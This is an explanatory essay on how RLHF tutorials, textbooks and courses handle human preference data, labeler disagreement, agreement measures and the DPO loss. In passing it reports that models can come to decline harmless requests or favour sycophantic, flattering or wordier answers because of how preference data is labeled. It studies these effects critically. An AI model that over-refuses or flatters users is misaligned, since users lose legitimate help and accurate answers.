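# How teaching materials on reinforcement learning from human feedback cover preference data and disagreement between labelers

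## How a human judgment becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments about its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful, because the text contains common misconceptions along with their corrections, and the model can continue a prompt with either. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "a good answer" that a training program could maximize, but most people can look at two answers and say which is better. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a training signal. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarizing text. OpenAI then extended it to a broad range of written requests and named the resulting models InstructGPT.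 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes both the earlier research and InstructGPT.

Books, courses, lectures, tutorials and software documentation that teach RLHF to newcomers vary considerably in how much they say about the labelers whose choices become training data. Following one choice through the whole process helps show what a guide can leave out.

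### From two answers to an updated model

Suppose a model gets a prompt asking for the capital of France. It answers twice, with some randomness in the wording, and produces "Paris." and "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." (Both answers come from *Lecture 8* of an online course by the researcher Nathan Lambert.) A labeler, a person who compares or rates model outputs, reads both and picks the longer one. A labeler instructed to reward brevity would probably have picked the other. Either choice adds one preference pair to the dataset, made up of the prompt, one answer marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected".

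Lambert points out in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that "chosen" means only that the labeler preferred that answer to the other one shown. Even if both answers are wrong, the pair can still be useful for training.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps. First, labelers write model answers by hand, and the language model is trained to imitate them. Then labelers compare outputs, and the researchers use the comparisons to train a reward model. The reward model is a second language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number instead of more text. It is trained to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts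 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model's scores are only accurate for text that resembles its training data.

A single preference pair has little effect. But if many labelers prefer answers with the extra fact, the reward model will score such answers higher, and the updated model will start mentioning the Eiffel Tower to people who asked only for the name of a city. Labelers take no part in this last step. OpenAI's reward-model dataset had about 33,000 prompts with human rankings, while the 31,000 prompts for the last step had no human labels.

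### What the formulas take as input

The link between a choice and a score is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it gives the probability that $y_1$ wins the comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

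The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The reward-modeling chapter of Lambert's textbook derives the training loss for one pair step by step. The loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model scores the chosen answer higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer higher by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

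The formula takes a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the labeler preferred. It has no term for who the labeler was, what instructions they followed, or whether another labeler would have chosen differently.

Disagreement between labelers can still affect the fitted gap. Suppose 100 labelers judged the two answers about Paris, 73 preferred the longer one, and all 100 judgments went into the dataset. The gap that fits best is then $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1, which is smaller than it would be if nearly everyone had agreed. But the gap doesn't show why the labelers split. It would be the same if all 100 were wavering or if 73 always wanted detail and 27 always wanted brevity.

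The usual justification for the formula supports the interpretation that labelers waver. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the formula follows from assuming that each option has one hidden value, which people perceive with random error that follows a particular distribution. They also describe extensions that add a coefficient for how precise a given labeler is, which the standard formula fixes at 1 for everyone. On its own, this coefficient describes how reliably a labeler reports the shared value, so it does not allow for a labeler who values something else.

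A popular alternative drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of the reinforcement learning step, which is to maximize the expected score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the updated model $\pi$ has drifted from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

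Here $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_c) - d(y_r)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

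The average runs over all preference pairs, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $d(y)$ measures how much likelier it makes an answer than the reference copy does. The loss falls when the model makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the reference copy, than the rejected one. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, writes the loss in four lines of code, which take $\beta$ and the log-probabilities of the two answers under the two models. DPO needs the same three items of data as a reward model (prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer). Neither uses information about who the labeler was, what instructions they had or whether other labelers disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues define the dataset as a list of such triples and note that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets.

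DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the labeler. Such a pair may come from a labeler's mistake or a considered minority view, and the loss treats the two identically. Training can also make a divided vote more lopsided. Suppose the reference copy was equally likely to give either answer about Paris, and take the 73–27 split from above. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution gives the longer answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a weaker penalty, the odds become $(73/27)^{10}$, or roughly 20,000 to 1. Real training runs won't land exactly on this solution, but a weak penalty still pushes the model towards giving the majority's answer nearly every time.

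### Four decisions before training

If the formulas say nothing about where the labels came from, somebody has to settle that beforehand. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts the work into four sets of decisions:

- Who labels: how many people, with what qualifications, and whether they should be representative of a wider population. OpenAI screened its contractors with a test, for example.
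- What instructions they get: which criteria to apply, in what wording, and in what form to answer. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, supplied written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had made themselves. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from Anthropic, largely left crowdworkers to use their own idea of "helpful".
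- How someone checks their work: usually against a small set of "golden" labels from the researchers, against other labelers' answers to the same items, or both.
- How their judgments combine into one training signal, a step known as aggregation. The rule might be a majority vote, or it might keep the percentage of labelers on each side.

Labelers' preferences can be combined without anyone deciding to combine them. At Anthropic, the person chatting with the model picked the better answer at each turn, so each comparison normally had one judge. Training a single reward model on everyone's choices later combined them. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling disagreement between labelers, learning each person's preferences separately or learning the group's average, and report that learning the average is more common. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human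 Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the idea that one model can successfully represent several people's preferences among the field's presumptions.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare labelers is by their agreement rate, the share of items on which two labelers choose the same answer. If two labelers agree on 73 of 100 pairs, their agreement rate is 73%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) estimated about the same rate between its labelers and the researchers. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50 of the 100 pairs, so 73% is less agreement than it may seem.

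Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ for the rate expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose each labeler picks the first answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first answer on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both pick the second on another 0.25, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. This can be read as if the labelers had shared a standard on 46 of every 100 pairs and guessed on the other 54, agreeing by luck on 27 of those.

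The correction for chance depends on the labelers' habits. If both picked the first answer 80% of the time, perhaps out of laziness, chance agreement would be 0.68 and the same 73 matches would give a kappa of only 0.16. The correction also depends on how many answers the labelers choose from. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four, where guessing evenly among them yields 25% agreement, so a rate of 60% there corresponds to a kappa of 0.47, about the same as 73% on pairs. This makes raw agreement rates from different projects hard to compare. Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures whether the labelers are right.

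### Ratings, rankings and binarization

The form of the labeler's judgment matters too. A rating scores a single answer, such as 4 out of 5, while a ranking puts two or more answers in order. Ratings can also be turned into preference pairs. The makers of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from an AI model, paired the highest-rated answer with a randomly selected lower-rated one. But Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI judges.

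Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had labelers rank between 4 and 9 answers per prompt. Every two answers in a ranking form a pair, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The 36 pairs from a ranking of 9 answers all come from one person's ordering, so they are much less informative than 36 independent judgments. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together and treated each pair as a separate example, the reward model overfitted, so they switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt as a group.

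Most pairwise comparisons also record how much better one answer is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, where the even number of points rules out a tie. Both usually end up as one chosen and one rejected answer, a reduction known as binarization. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons where the labeler had expressed only the weakest available preference and gave all the others equal weight. On an eight-point scale, that works out as follows:

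| Labeler's mark | Judgment | What enters the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | A is better, from greatly to moderately | A chosen, B rejected |
| 4 | A is barely better | Nothing |
| 5 | B is barely better | Nothing |
| 6, 7 or 8 | B is better, from moderately to greatly | B chosen, A rejected |

A labeler who found one answer dangerous and the other fine (a mark of 1) therefore produces the same record as one who mildly preferred the tone of one answer (a mark of 3). Near-ties do not appear in the dataset, so the labelers seem more decided than they were.

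It is less clear how much this matters. Meta's Llama 2 team put the strength of preference back into the loss function by requiring a wider gap in scores for stronger preferences. For example, with ratings of 5 and 2, the required margin could be 3. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements from it. This suggests that preference strength may not help a large, well-resourced project much, at least when used this way. It isn't evidence about the other information a preference pair omits, such as the labeler's identity and instructions, because the margin never included it.

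Guides cover this process in three ways. Some start with a finished file of preference pairs. Others explain how to collect preferences well, including the choice of scales, instructions, vendors and quality checks. A third group discusses whose preferences count, and treats the choice of labelers and the handling of their disagreements as part of what the model learns.

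## Guides that take the preference dataset as given

The quickest way to train a model on preferences is to download pairs that somebody else has already labeled, and many hands-on guides begin there. Hugging Face's *Hands-On Exercise* is typical. It belongs to the "smol course", a course on training small language models. Hugging Face hosts open models and datasets and also maintains TRL, a software library for this kind of training. The learner applies DPO to SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, in five steps:

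1. Load `Anthropic/hh-rlhf`, the dataset from Bai and colleagues' research at Anthropic, with one line of code.
2. Print the number of pairs, the column names and the first pair.
3. Keep the first 10,000 pairs and fill in about twenty training options.
4. Run 1,000 training steps on a rented GPU, which takes one to two hours.
5. Try four prompts on the new model and submit it to the course leaderboard.

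The learner sees the data only in Step 2. In the example, a user asks for English cuss words. The chosen answer politely declines, and the rejected one lists some. The exercise doesn't mention who made that choice or whether anyone had told them to favor refusals. The example itself is doubtful, because the code prints only the two answers, while the "expected output" below it also includes the prompt. Anthropic's paper has some of the missing information, but the learner would have to look it up.

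In step 3, the script takes the first 10,000 rows instead of a random sample. If the file groups similar tasks or labelers together, the model will learn mostly from whichever come first.

The theory lesson before the exercise, Hugging Face's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, is more relevant. It mentions in one sentence that a dataset can include "annotator agreement" as extra information, and in another that clear guidelines make labels consistent. It doesn't cover how to write such guidelines or measure agreement.

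### One word in a command

Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* covers the same task on Tinker, the company's service for training models. One command starts the run, and the setting `dataset=hhh` selects the data. The guide describes three ready-made datasets in one line each: Anthropic's "Helpful-Harmless-Honest" dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and a binarized version of UltraFeedback. The first two record people's choices, while UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model's ratings. A learner who changes `hhh` to `ultrafeedback` therefore switches from human to AI feedback, but the descriptions don't mention this. The guide's only advice on collecting preferences is its last tip, "collect on-policy preferences", meaning judgments on answers from the model in training.

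The current TRL documentation also takes the preference dataset as given. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* opens with a few lines of code that load UltraFeedback and start training. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* uses the same file twice, once for DPO and once to train a reward model, without explaining where its labels came from. In VeOmni's *Qwen3 DPO training guide*, written for a different library, the "Prepare the dataset" step consists of downloading that file.

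The TRL documentation illustrates the required columns with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". This explains the format well but represents preference data poorly, since hardly any two labelers would disagree about it. An older PyTorch documentation page, *preference datasets*, uses the word "ground-truth" for the label, which it describes as a human annotator's choice under some pre-set criterion.

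Disagreement does have one place in the TRL documentation, in a table of loss functions. The option named "robust" is for "noisy preferences", and the user sets a probability $\varepsilon$, below 0.5, that a label got flipped. Write $\ell_{+}$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as recorded and $\ell_{-}$ for the loss with the two answers swapped. The corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{+} - \varepsilon\,\ell_{-}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

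In the earlier example, 73 of 100 labelers preferred the longer answer about Paris. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.27, the corrected loss averaged over the 100 votes equals the loss for a unanimous vote. This is the right result if the other 27 labelers misclicked, but if they wanted a shorter answer, the correction removes their preference from the training signal. The documentation has no guidance on telling these cases apart, and the learner couldn't do so from the three columns anyway.

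### A warning, then a download

Some tutorials mention bias in preference data but don't pursue it. Schmid (2024), in *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face*, listed four sources of preference pairs: existing open collections, pairs made by AI models (such as UltraFeedback), pairs made by people (such as Anthropic's dataset) and mixtures. In two sentences totaling 38 words, Schmid then warned that a dataset can carry the biases of the people or AI models behind it, and recommended drawing on diverse feedback. In the next paragraph, Schmid chose a cleaned-up copy of UltraFeedback. The tutorial doesn't examine that dataset for these biases or discuss how diverse its feedback is.

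Schmid also wrote that the best dataset would represent the preferences of the learner's own users or customers. For learners without such data, the tutorial suggested generating pairs with models of different quality, as in an existing dataset where GPT-4's answers are always accepted and a Llama model's are always rejected. Such labels record only which model wrote each answer. Nobody has compared the two texts, so a pair is wrong whenever the weaker model wrote the better answer.

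The tutorial gives no agreement rate for the training pairs. It does cite one for evaluation. Schmid used GPT-4 Turbo to grade the finished model and supported this with a finding of 80% agreement between strong language models and people.

### Pairs without a labeler

Other guides have the learner make the pairs with a rule. In *Post-training of LLMs*, a short online course from DeepLearning.AI, Zhu demonstrates DPO by training a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model to call itself "Deep Qwen". The code has the model answer prompts such as "Who are you?" from a dataset of about 1,000. It labels each answer as rejected, and labels a copy with "Qwen" changed to "Deep Qwen" as chosen. After full training, the model introduces itself as Deep Qwen and still names the same developer.

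According to its description, the course teaches how to curate high-quality data, and this lesson spends a good part of its time on building the dataset. However, the curation consists of search and replace. The developer decides the "preference", and no second labeler could reasonably dispute it.

Raschka's *Generating A Preference Dataset With Llama 3.1 70B And Ollama*, a supplement to a textbook on building language models, lists three ways to make a preference dataset: people rank a model's answers, a language model ranks them, or a language model is told to write a better and a worse answer. Raschka uses the third. For each of 1,100 short exercises, the code picks "polite" or "impolite" at random and asks Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to rewrite the correct answer that way. It marks the rewrite as preferred if it is polite, and otherwise marks the original as preferred. The dataset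 took 17 minutes to make. *A brief introduction to DPO*, Raschka's notebook that trains a model on these pairs, explains their origin only in a single line naming the notebook that made them.

A simple rule can still produce questionable labels. One pair prefers "A suitable antonym for 'complicated' would be 'simple'" to "An antonym of 'complicated' is 'simple'". The chosen answer is wordier, but it isn't obviously more polite. Raschka warns in *dpo vs supervised finetuning* that a model can learn repeated preferences for verbosity or certain phrases more strongly than intended, and concludes that constructing and reviewing pairs matters as much as the optimization method. The short article doesn't go into how to review them.

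Preference labels are easier to justify when answers are either right or wrong. *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO* (Schmid, 2025) uses grade-school math problems instead of the earlier tutorial's ready-made dataset. The model writes four solutions to each problem, and a script checks the final answers and labels a correct solution as preferred over an incorrect one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the script skips the problem. Training on about 1,900 pairs raised the model's score on GSM8K, a math test, by about 5 points to 59%. Schmid describes the chosen answers as aligned with "human preferences", although they were selected only by a text-matching rule, which Schmid calls naive.

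The table shows how much each guide tells a reader about its labels.

| Guide | Preference pairs | Origin of the labels | Labelers, instructions and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, smol course exercise | Anthropic's dataset | The dataset's name | Nothing |
| Hugging Face, smol course theory lesson | None in particular | Nothing | Two sentences |
| Thinking Machines, Tinker guide | Choice of three datasets | One line per dataset | Nothing |
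| Hugging Face, TRL documentation | UltraFeedback | The dataset's name | One table entry, on noisy labels |
| Schmid, 2024 | Cleaned UltraFeedback | One item in a list of four methods | Two sentences on bias and diversity |
| Zhu, DPO lesson | Answers with the name replaced | The code, explained step by step | No labelers involved |
| Raschka, data notebook | Polite and less polite answers | A full notebook, including the prompt | No labelers involved; human ranking listed as an option |
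| Schmid, 2025 | Correct and incorrect solutions | About two paragraphs and a script | No labelers involved |

The guides that explain their labels best are the ones that generate them with a rule, without human labelers. This isn't very surprising, since a rule is easier to show in a few lines of code than a labeling project. As a result, a learner who works through all the guides will know how to make an artificial preference pair but very little about how to obtain a human one.

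### Why start from a finished dataset

There are good reasons to teach with an existing dataset, and the most obvious is the cost of collecting a new one. Lambert considers DPO's greatest impact to be that it made experimenting easier, because it needs less computing power and is simpler to implement than earlier methods. A guide that first required thousands of human judgments would make experimenting harder again. Professional teams often avoid collecting these judgments too, and Lambert reports that many newcomers to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so a guide's author may have no well-documented human dataset to offer.

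A fixed dataset also makes results comparable. If two learners start from the same model and the same pairs, any difference between their results must come from the algorithm, the settings or chance. The leaderboard in Hugging Face's *Submit your final project!* is much more informative when learners share a model and dataset. Teachers also want work they can check. The default project of CSE 5525 (2026), a university course whose students train on Tinker, puts "a correct and reproducible training pipeline" first among its goals.

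Another advantage of teaching with artificial pairs is that the learner can easily tell whether training worked, by checking whether the model calls itself Deep Qwen. Success is much harder to recognize after training on Anthropic's dataset. The smol course's test prompts include how to handle a disagreement with a friend and what to do when you see someone being bullied, and sensible people would give different answers to both.

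The algorithm doesn't depend on the dataset. The TRL documentation shows how to convert a collection of programming answers by renaming its "accepted" column to "chosen", and Thinking Machines lets users add their own dataset. Someone who has learned DPO on UltraFeedback can run the same code on judgments from their own customers.

This last argument overlooks that learners who can reuse the code have had no practice in producing the data it needs. Hugging Face's theory lesson recommends at least 1,000 high-quality pairs for a specialized task and 10,000 or more for "robust alignment". Someone who follows that advice with their own data has to find labelers, write instructions for them, and decide what to do when two of them disagree, and the course doesn't prepare them for any of this. The argument from cost explains why learners shouldn't have to collect labels themselves, but it doesn't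 justify leaving out a paragraph on how Anthropic collected its labels, which would cost almost nothing to add.

### Gaps that affect the training run

Learners need some of the information these guides omit about the data's origin to interpret the results of the exercise itself, so they can't leave the whole topic for later.

Accuracy is one example. Thinking Machines prints a sample log in which the model, early in training, matches the label on 57% of pairs. Whether that is poor, and what would be good, depends on how often labelers agree with each other. Suppose that two labelers agree on 73% of pairs, and that each pair in the dataset carries the label of one randomly chosen labeler. A perfect predictor of the majority's choice would then match between 73% and 84% of the labels on new pairs. It would match 73% if labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and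 84% if the majority were the same size on every pair. A learner who doesn't know the agreement rate can't tell that a model at 72% may have little left to learn, and might keep adjusting settings.

Another example is $\beta$, which Hugging Face's exercise and the tutorials by Thinking Machines and Schmid all set to 0.1. As shown earlier, a penalty this weak pushes a model towards the majority's answer even when the vote was divided, so learners who know that their labelers were divided might want a higher value.

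Hugging Face's theory lesson would mislead them here. It describes lower values of $\beta$ as more conservative and closer to the reference model, and recommends lowering $\beta$ if the model overfits to the preferences. According to the formula, it's the other way round, as Schmid and Raschka's *A brief introduction to DPO* both correctly explain. (In a short run, other settings such as the learning rate may matter more.)

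The learner also can't tell why the finished model behaves as it does. If SmolLM3 starts declining harmless requests after the smol course exercise, the instructions might have told labelers to reward caution, the labelers themselves might have been cautious, or the first 10,000 rows might happen to contain many refusals. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but all three would produce the same columns of text.

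These gaps matter much less for the pairs made by rules. A script that checks arithmetic doesn't need an agreement rate, and Raschka's readers can inspect the exact prompt behind every label. The criticism applies mainly to guides built on Anthropic's dataset, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, where people or an AI model judged the responses and others might have judged them differently.

### Student projects at Stanford

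Learners can carry these habits into research, as university coursework shows. *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models* is the default project for CS 224R, a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. Students implement DPO on a small Qwen model, add a second algorithm, and then explore a technique of their choice. Several groups in 2025 trained on UltraFeedback.

In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Ferreira (2025) were more suspicious of preference data than most guide writers are. They started from research showing that people often prefer answers that match their existing beliefs over accurate ones, and asked whether training on such flawed preferences damages a model. They trained one model on UltraFeedback and three on versions in which another AI model had rewritten the chosen answers in an authoritative, sycophantic or persuasive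 style.

One report describes UltraFeedback as "high-quality human preference judgments", but the labels came from an AI model. Its UltraFeedback result therefore can't show what training on people's preferences does. Anyone who knows the dataset from a line of code in a guide about "human preferences" could easily make the same mistake about the labels.

On a standard set of tests, the model fine-tuned on example answers beat the other models in the comparison 78% of the time on accuracy and 64% of the time on calibration, which concerns whether a model expresses the right amount of uncertainty. After DPO on UltraFeedback, these rates fell to 56% and 16%. On accuracy, the persuasive version won 68% of the time and the authoritative version 30%. Breuch and Ferreira conclude that careful curation of preference data is as critical as the choice of technique. However, differences in training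 also make the results hard to interpret. They trained the UltraFeedback model for two full passes with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and the stylized versions for only 100 steps with a $\beta$ of 0.0075. They acknowledge this confound, which means that the gap between UltraFeedback and the stylized versions may owe as much to the settings as to the data. The three stylized versions shared their settings, so comparing them gives better evidence that the chosen answers made a difference.

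More recent CS 224R work uses a task with checkable answers. Li's *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown* follows the project's standard sequence of training stages on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The middle stage uses IPO, a relative of DPO. *cs224r-default-project-ipo* (ba144220, 2026), the model card for another student's version, lists a ready-made file of chosen and rejected Countdown solutions as the training data. Arithmetic settles whether a solution reaches the target, so nobody can mistake an AI model's preferences for human ones. But students who follow this route also never handle a pair that two people might judge differently.

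## Guides that teach data collection as a craft

Some guides start earlier, with answers that nobody has judged yet. The main ones are an August 2026 textbook on reinforcement learning, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, and courses at Stanford and Brandeis. These guides teach how a team gets people to choose between answers, and students in the courses do some of the choosing themselves.

### Buying judgments from a vendor

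Lambert, in *Preference Data*, chapter 11 of the textbook, gives the fullest account of how a company obtains human preferences. One early topic is the interface, meaning what the labeler sees on the screen. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the lecture that goes with the chapter, shows five kinds:

- Anthropic's research tool, where a labeler chats with the model, picks one of two answers and can add notes.
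- ChatGPT's side-by-side test, which shows ordinary users two answers and asks for the better one.
- Arena, a public site for comparing models, with an extra button for a tie.
- A demo from the Allen Institute for AI, with thumbs up and thumbs down for a single answer.
- Image generators such as Midjourney, which offer several pictures and record the user's selection.

The interface limits what a team can train on. A thumbs-down rates only one answer, so it doesn't make a preference pair, and the team needs a different algorithm to train on it. Smaller details may matter too. For example, users can find a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too quickly. Researchers have hardly studied these details, and Lambert considers interface design more art than science.

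Long conversations add a complication, which Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman. Someone who judges answers to their own prompt may prefer the one that flatters them, so it might be better to have another person judge. But the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer, so the prompt writer would have to wait for the other person's choice before writing the next message.

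Most of the practical advice is about buying the data. A team agrees on written instructions with a vendor, which organizes the labelers and delivers their judgments in weekly batches. If the task needs programmers or mathematicians, the team has to book them weeks ahead. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The team uses the first weeks to adjust its goals and method, and expects to discard a larger share of these early batches because of quality problems. By week 4 or 5, the data should visibly improve the model. If a team spent the money evenly and discarded all the data from the first two weeks, it would lose about $167,000.

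The team can't easily store the data until it is ready to use it, either, because preference data works best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert describes a team that buys human preferences for the first time without enough RLHF experience. Its scores don't improve, and in the last weeks it has to keep collecting judgments on answers from models it isn't confident in.

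Lambert also reports that vendors favor famous customers and large budgets, and that some delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which helps explain why tutorial writers have so few well-documented human datasets to choose from.

The chapter has much less on the labelers. It covers labeling instructions in one short paragraph, which describes them as long and intricate and cites OpenAI's document for InstructGPT as an example. It gives no advice on how to screen labelers or how many should judge each pair. It gives no agreement rates and doesn't explain how to measure agreement.

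This is a surprising gap, because a team that throws out early batches needs some way to tell good ones from bad ones. Lambert's main test is whether the data improves the model. That is what the buyer ultimately cares about, but the team learns the result late, and a disappointing one could come from poor labels or a poor training setup. The team could check agreement in the first week. If the vendor had a second person judge 5% of the pairs, the labeling would cost about 5% more. Low agreement wouldn't prove that the labels were bad, but the team would know where to look while it could still change the instructions.

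Readers also reach this material late. The chapter comes after those on reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO, and the accompanying course covers it in the eighth lecture. This order makes some sense, since a reader who doesn't know how training works won't see why old judgments lose value, and Lambert wants the whole training process in place before the first batch of data arrives. But many readers will stop once they can run DPO, knowing about as much about their labels as someone who followed a short tutorial.

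### Writing down what "better" means

*From “Labels” to Supervision Engineering* (Zhao, 2026) covers much of what Lambert leaves out. It is a lecture from COSI-230B, a Brandeis course devoted entirely to annotation, or data labeling. The lecture centers on what Zhao calls a "supervision contract", a written statement of what counts as a good answer, which criterion takes priority when two conflict, what is out of scope and how to handle edge cases. It is separate from the vendor's contract.

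Zhao's bad example is a single instruction to rate which response is better. Labelers then apply their own standards and can end up choosing a response for its length or style. The good example puts factual accuracy first, a direct answer second and brevity third. If both answers are equally accurate, labelers should prefer the shorter one, and if they are unsure about the facts, they should flag the pair for review.

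Even the good example contradicts itself. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but the longer one answers the question more directly. The list of priorities favors the longer answer, but the rule for ties favors the shorter one, so two careful labelers could disagree without either making a mistake. Zhao warns students that a first set of instructions is always wrong and tells them to budget for at least two revisions.

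In 2023, Lambert gave a conference tutorial on RLHF with a data labeling specialist who had spent four years at one of the largest labeling platforms. The specialist recommended that instructions include the goal, an overview of the interface, the required steps, good and bad examples, guidance for rare cases and reference material, a longer list than Zhao's. The specialist also found it very hard to write good instructions on the first attempt.

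Zhao's students practice by writing a contract for one-paragraph summaries of news articles. Later, groups of three or four get 15 minutes to plan the data for a customer service chatbot. Each group writes a contract, decides who should label and how many people it needs, names three possible failures and plans its quality checks. The budget covers either 50 hours of human labeling or 10 million tokens of text from a language model, or a mix of the two.

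At one minute per comparison, a group can collect 3,000 judgments in 50 hours. It can get one judgment on each of 3,000 pairs, or three on each of 1,000 pairs. The first plan covers more kinds of customer questions but doesn't measure agreement. The second shows the group which questions its labelers disagree on, and still provides the 1,000 pairs that Hugging Face's theory lesson gives as a minimum for a specialized task.

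Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets a shorter exercise of the same kind. Readers create a dataset of preferred and rejected answers for an assistant that helps run a computer network, and define at least three criteria for the labels. The exercise doesn't require them to rank the criteria, so they could finish it without deciding what happens when two conflict. In the book's own example of such an assistant, network operators compare its recommendations, while fixed rules enforce the limits on delay and data loss. This division is useful because a program can check whether a plan breaks a limit, which leaves the labelers only the questions that need judgment, such as whether an explanation is helpful.

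### Students as labelers

In a lecture almost four weeks later in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, Zhao (2026) has the class vote on a single pair of responses. The prompt is to explain opportunity cost to a high school student in two or three sentences. Response A has a formal definition, an example about studying instead of going to a concert, and a closing sentence on resource allocation. Response B describes opportunity cost as what you give up when you make a choice, with an example about a $15 lunch. The students read both in silence and then vote by raising their hands.

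Zhao waits until after the vote to point out that the class never agreed on any criteria. The students then discuss whether they rewarded accuracy, clarity or length, whether the words "high school student" affected their choice, and what a model would be like if their class had supplied all its preferences. Zhao reminds them that about 40 people did so for InstructGPT. According to the slides, response A is about four times as long as B. By word count it is about twice as long (78 words to 40), which is still enough for length to influence the vote.

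The last question, which Zhao calls the hard one, is how the students' disagreement would show up in a reward model trained on their votes. As with the two answers about Paris, a split vote would narrow the gap between the scores without showing why the minority disagreed. If the class recorded only the majority's choice, the minority's votes would be lost.

Two labelers following Zhao's own model contract could still disagree on this vote. Economists usually define opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative you give up, while response B counts "whatever else" you could have done with the money. A strict labeler could therefore choose A for accuracy, but one who considers both accurate enough for a teenager has to choose B because it is shorter. Written criteria give labelers fewer reasons to disagree, but applying them still takes judgment.

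Stanford's CS336, in which students build a language model from scratch, has used class exercises to show how hard labeling is under time pressure. According to *CS336 Lecture 15*, a set of notes on the 2025 lecture about RLHF, students first wrote example answers. Many of these were short and careless, and some followed a template or contained emojis. The students then compared pairs of answers with little time to check facts, and they often chose the longer answer even when it contained made-up claims. To find the errors, they would have had to check each claim separately. Paid labelers usually take around a minute per example, according to the notes.

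The notes also report that both people and AI judges prefer the longer answer about 60–70% of the time. This makes ordinary measures of success hard to interpret, because a program that always picked the longer answer would match 60–70% of such labels, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Zhao asks students whether they would change the instructions, correct for length, reweight the data, or accept the preference as real if length alone predicted their labels. The right choice depends on why labelers chose the longer answers. The preference is an error if they had no time to read, but if they wanted more detail, removing it would make the model worse for them.

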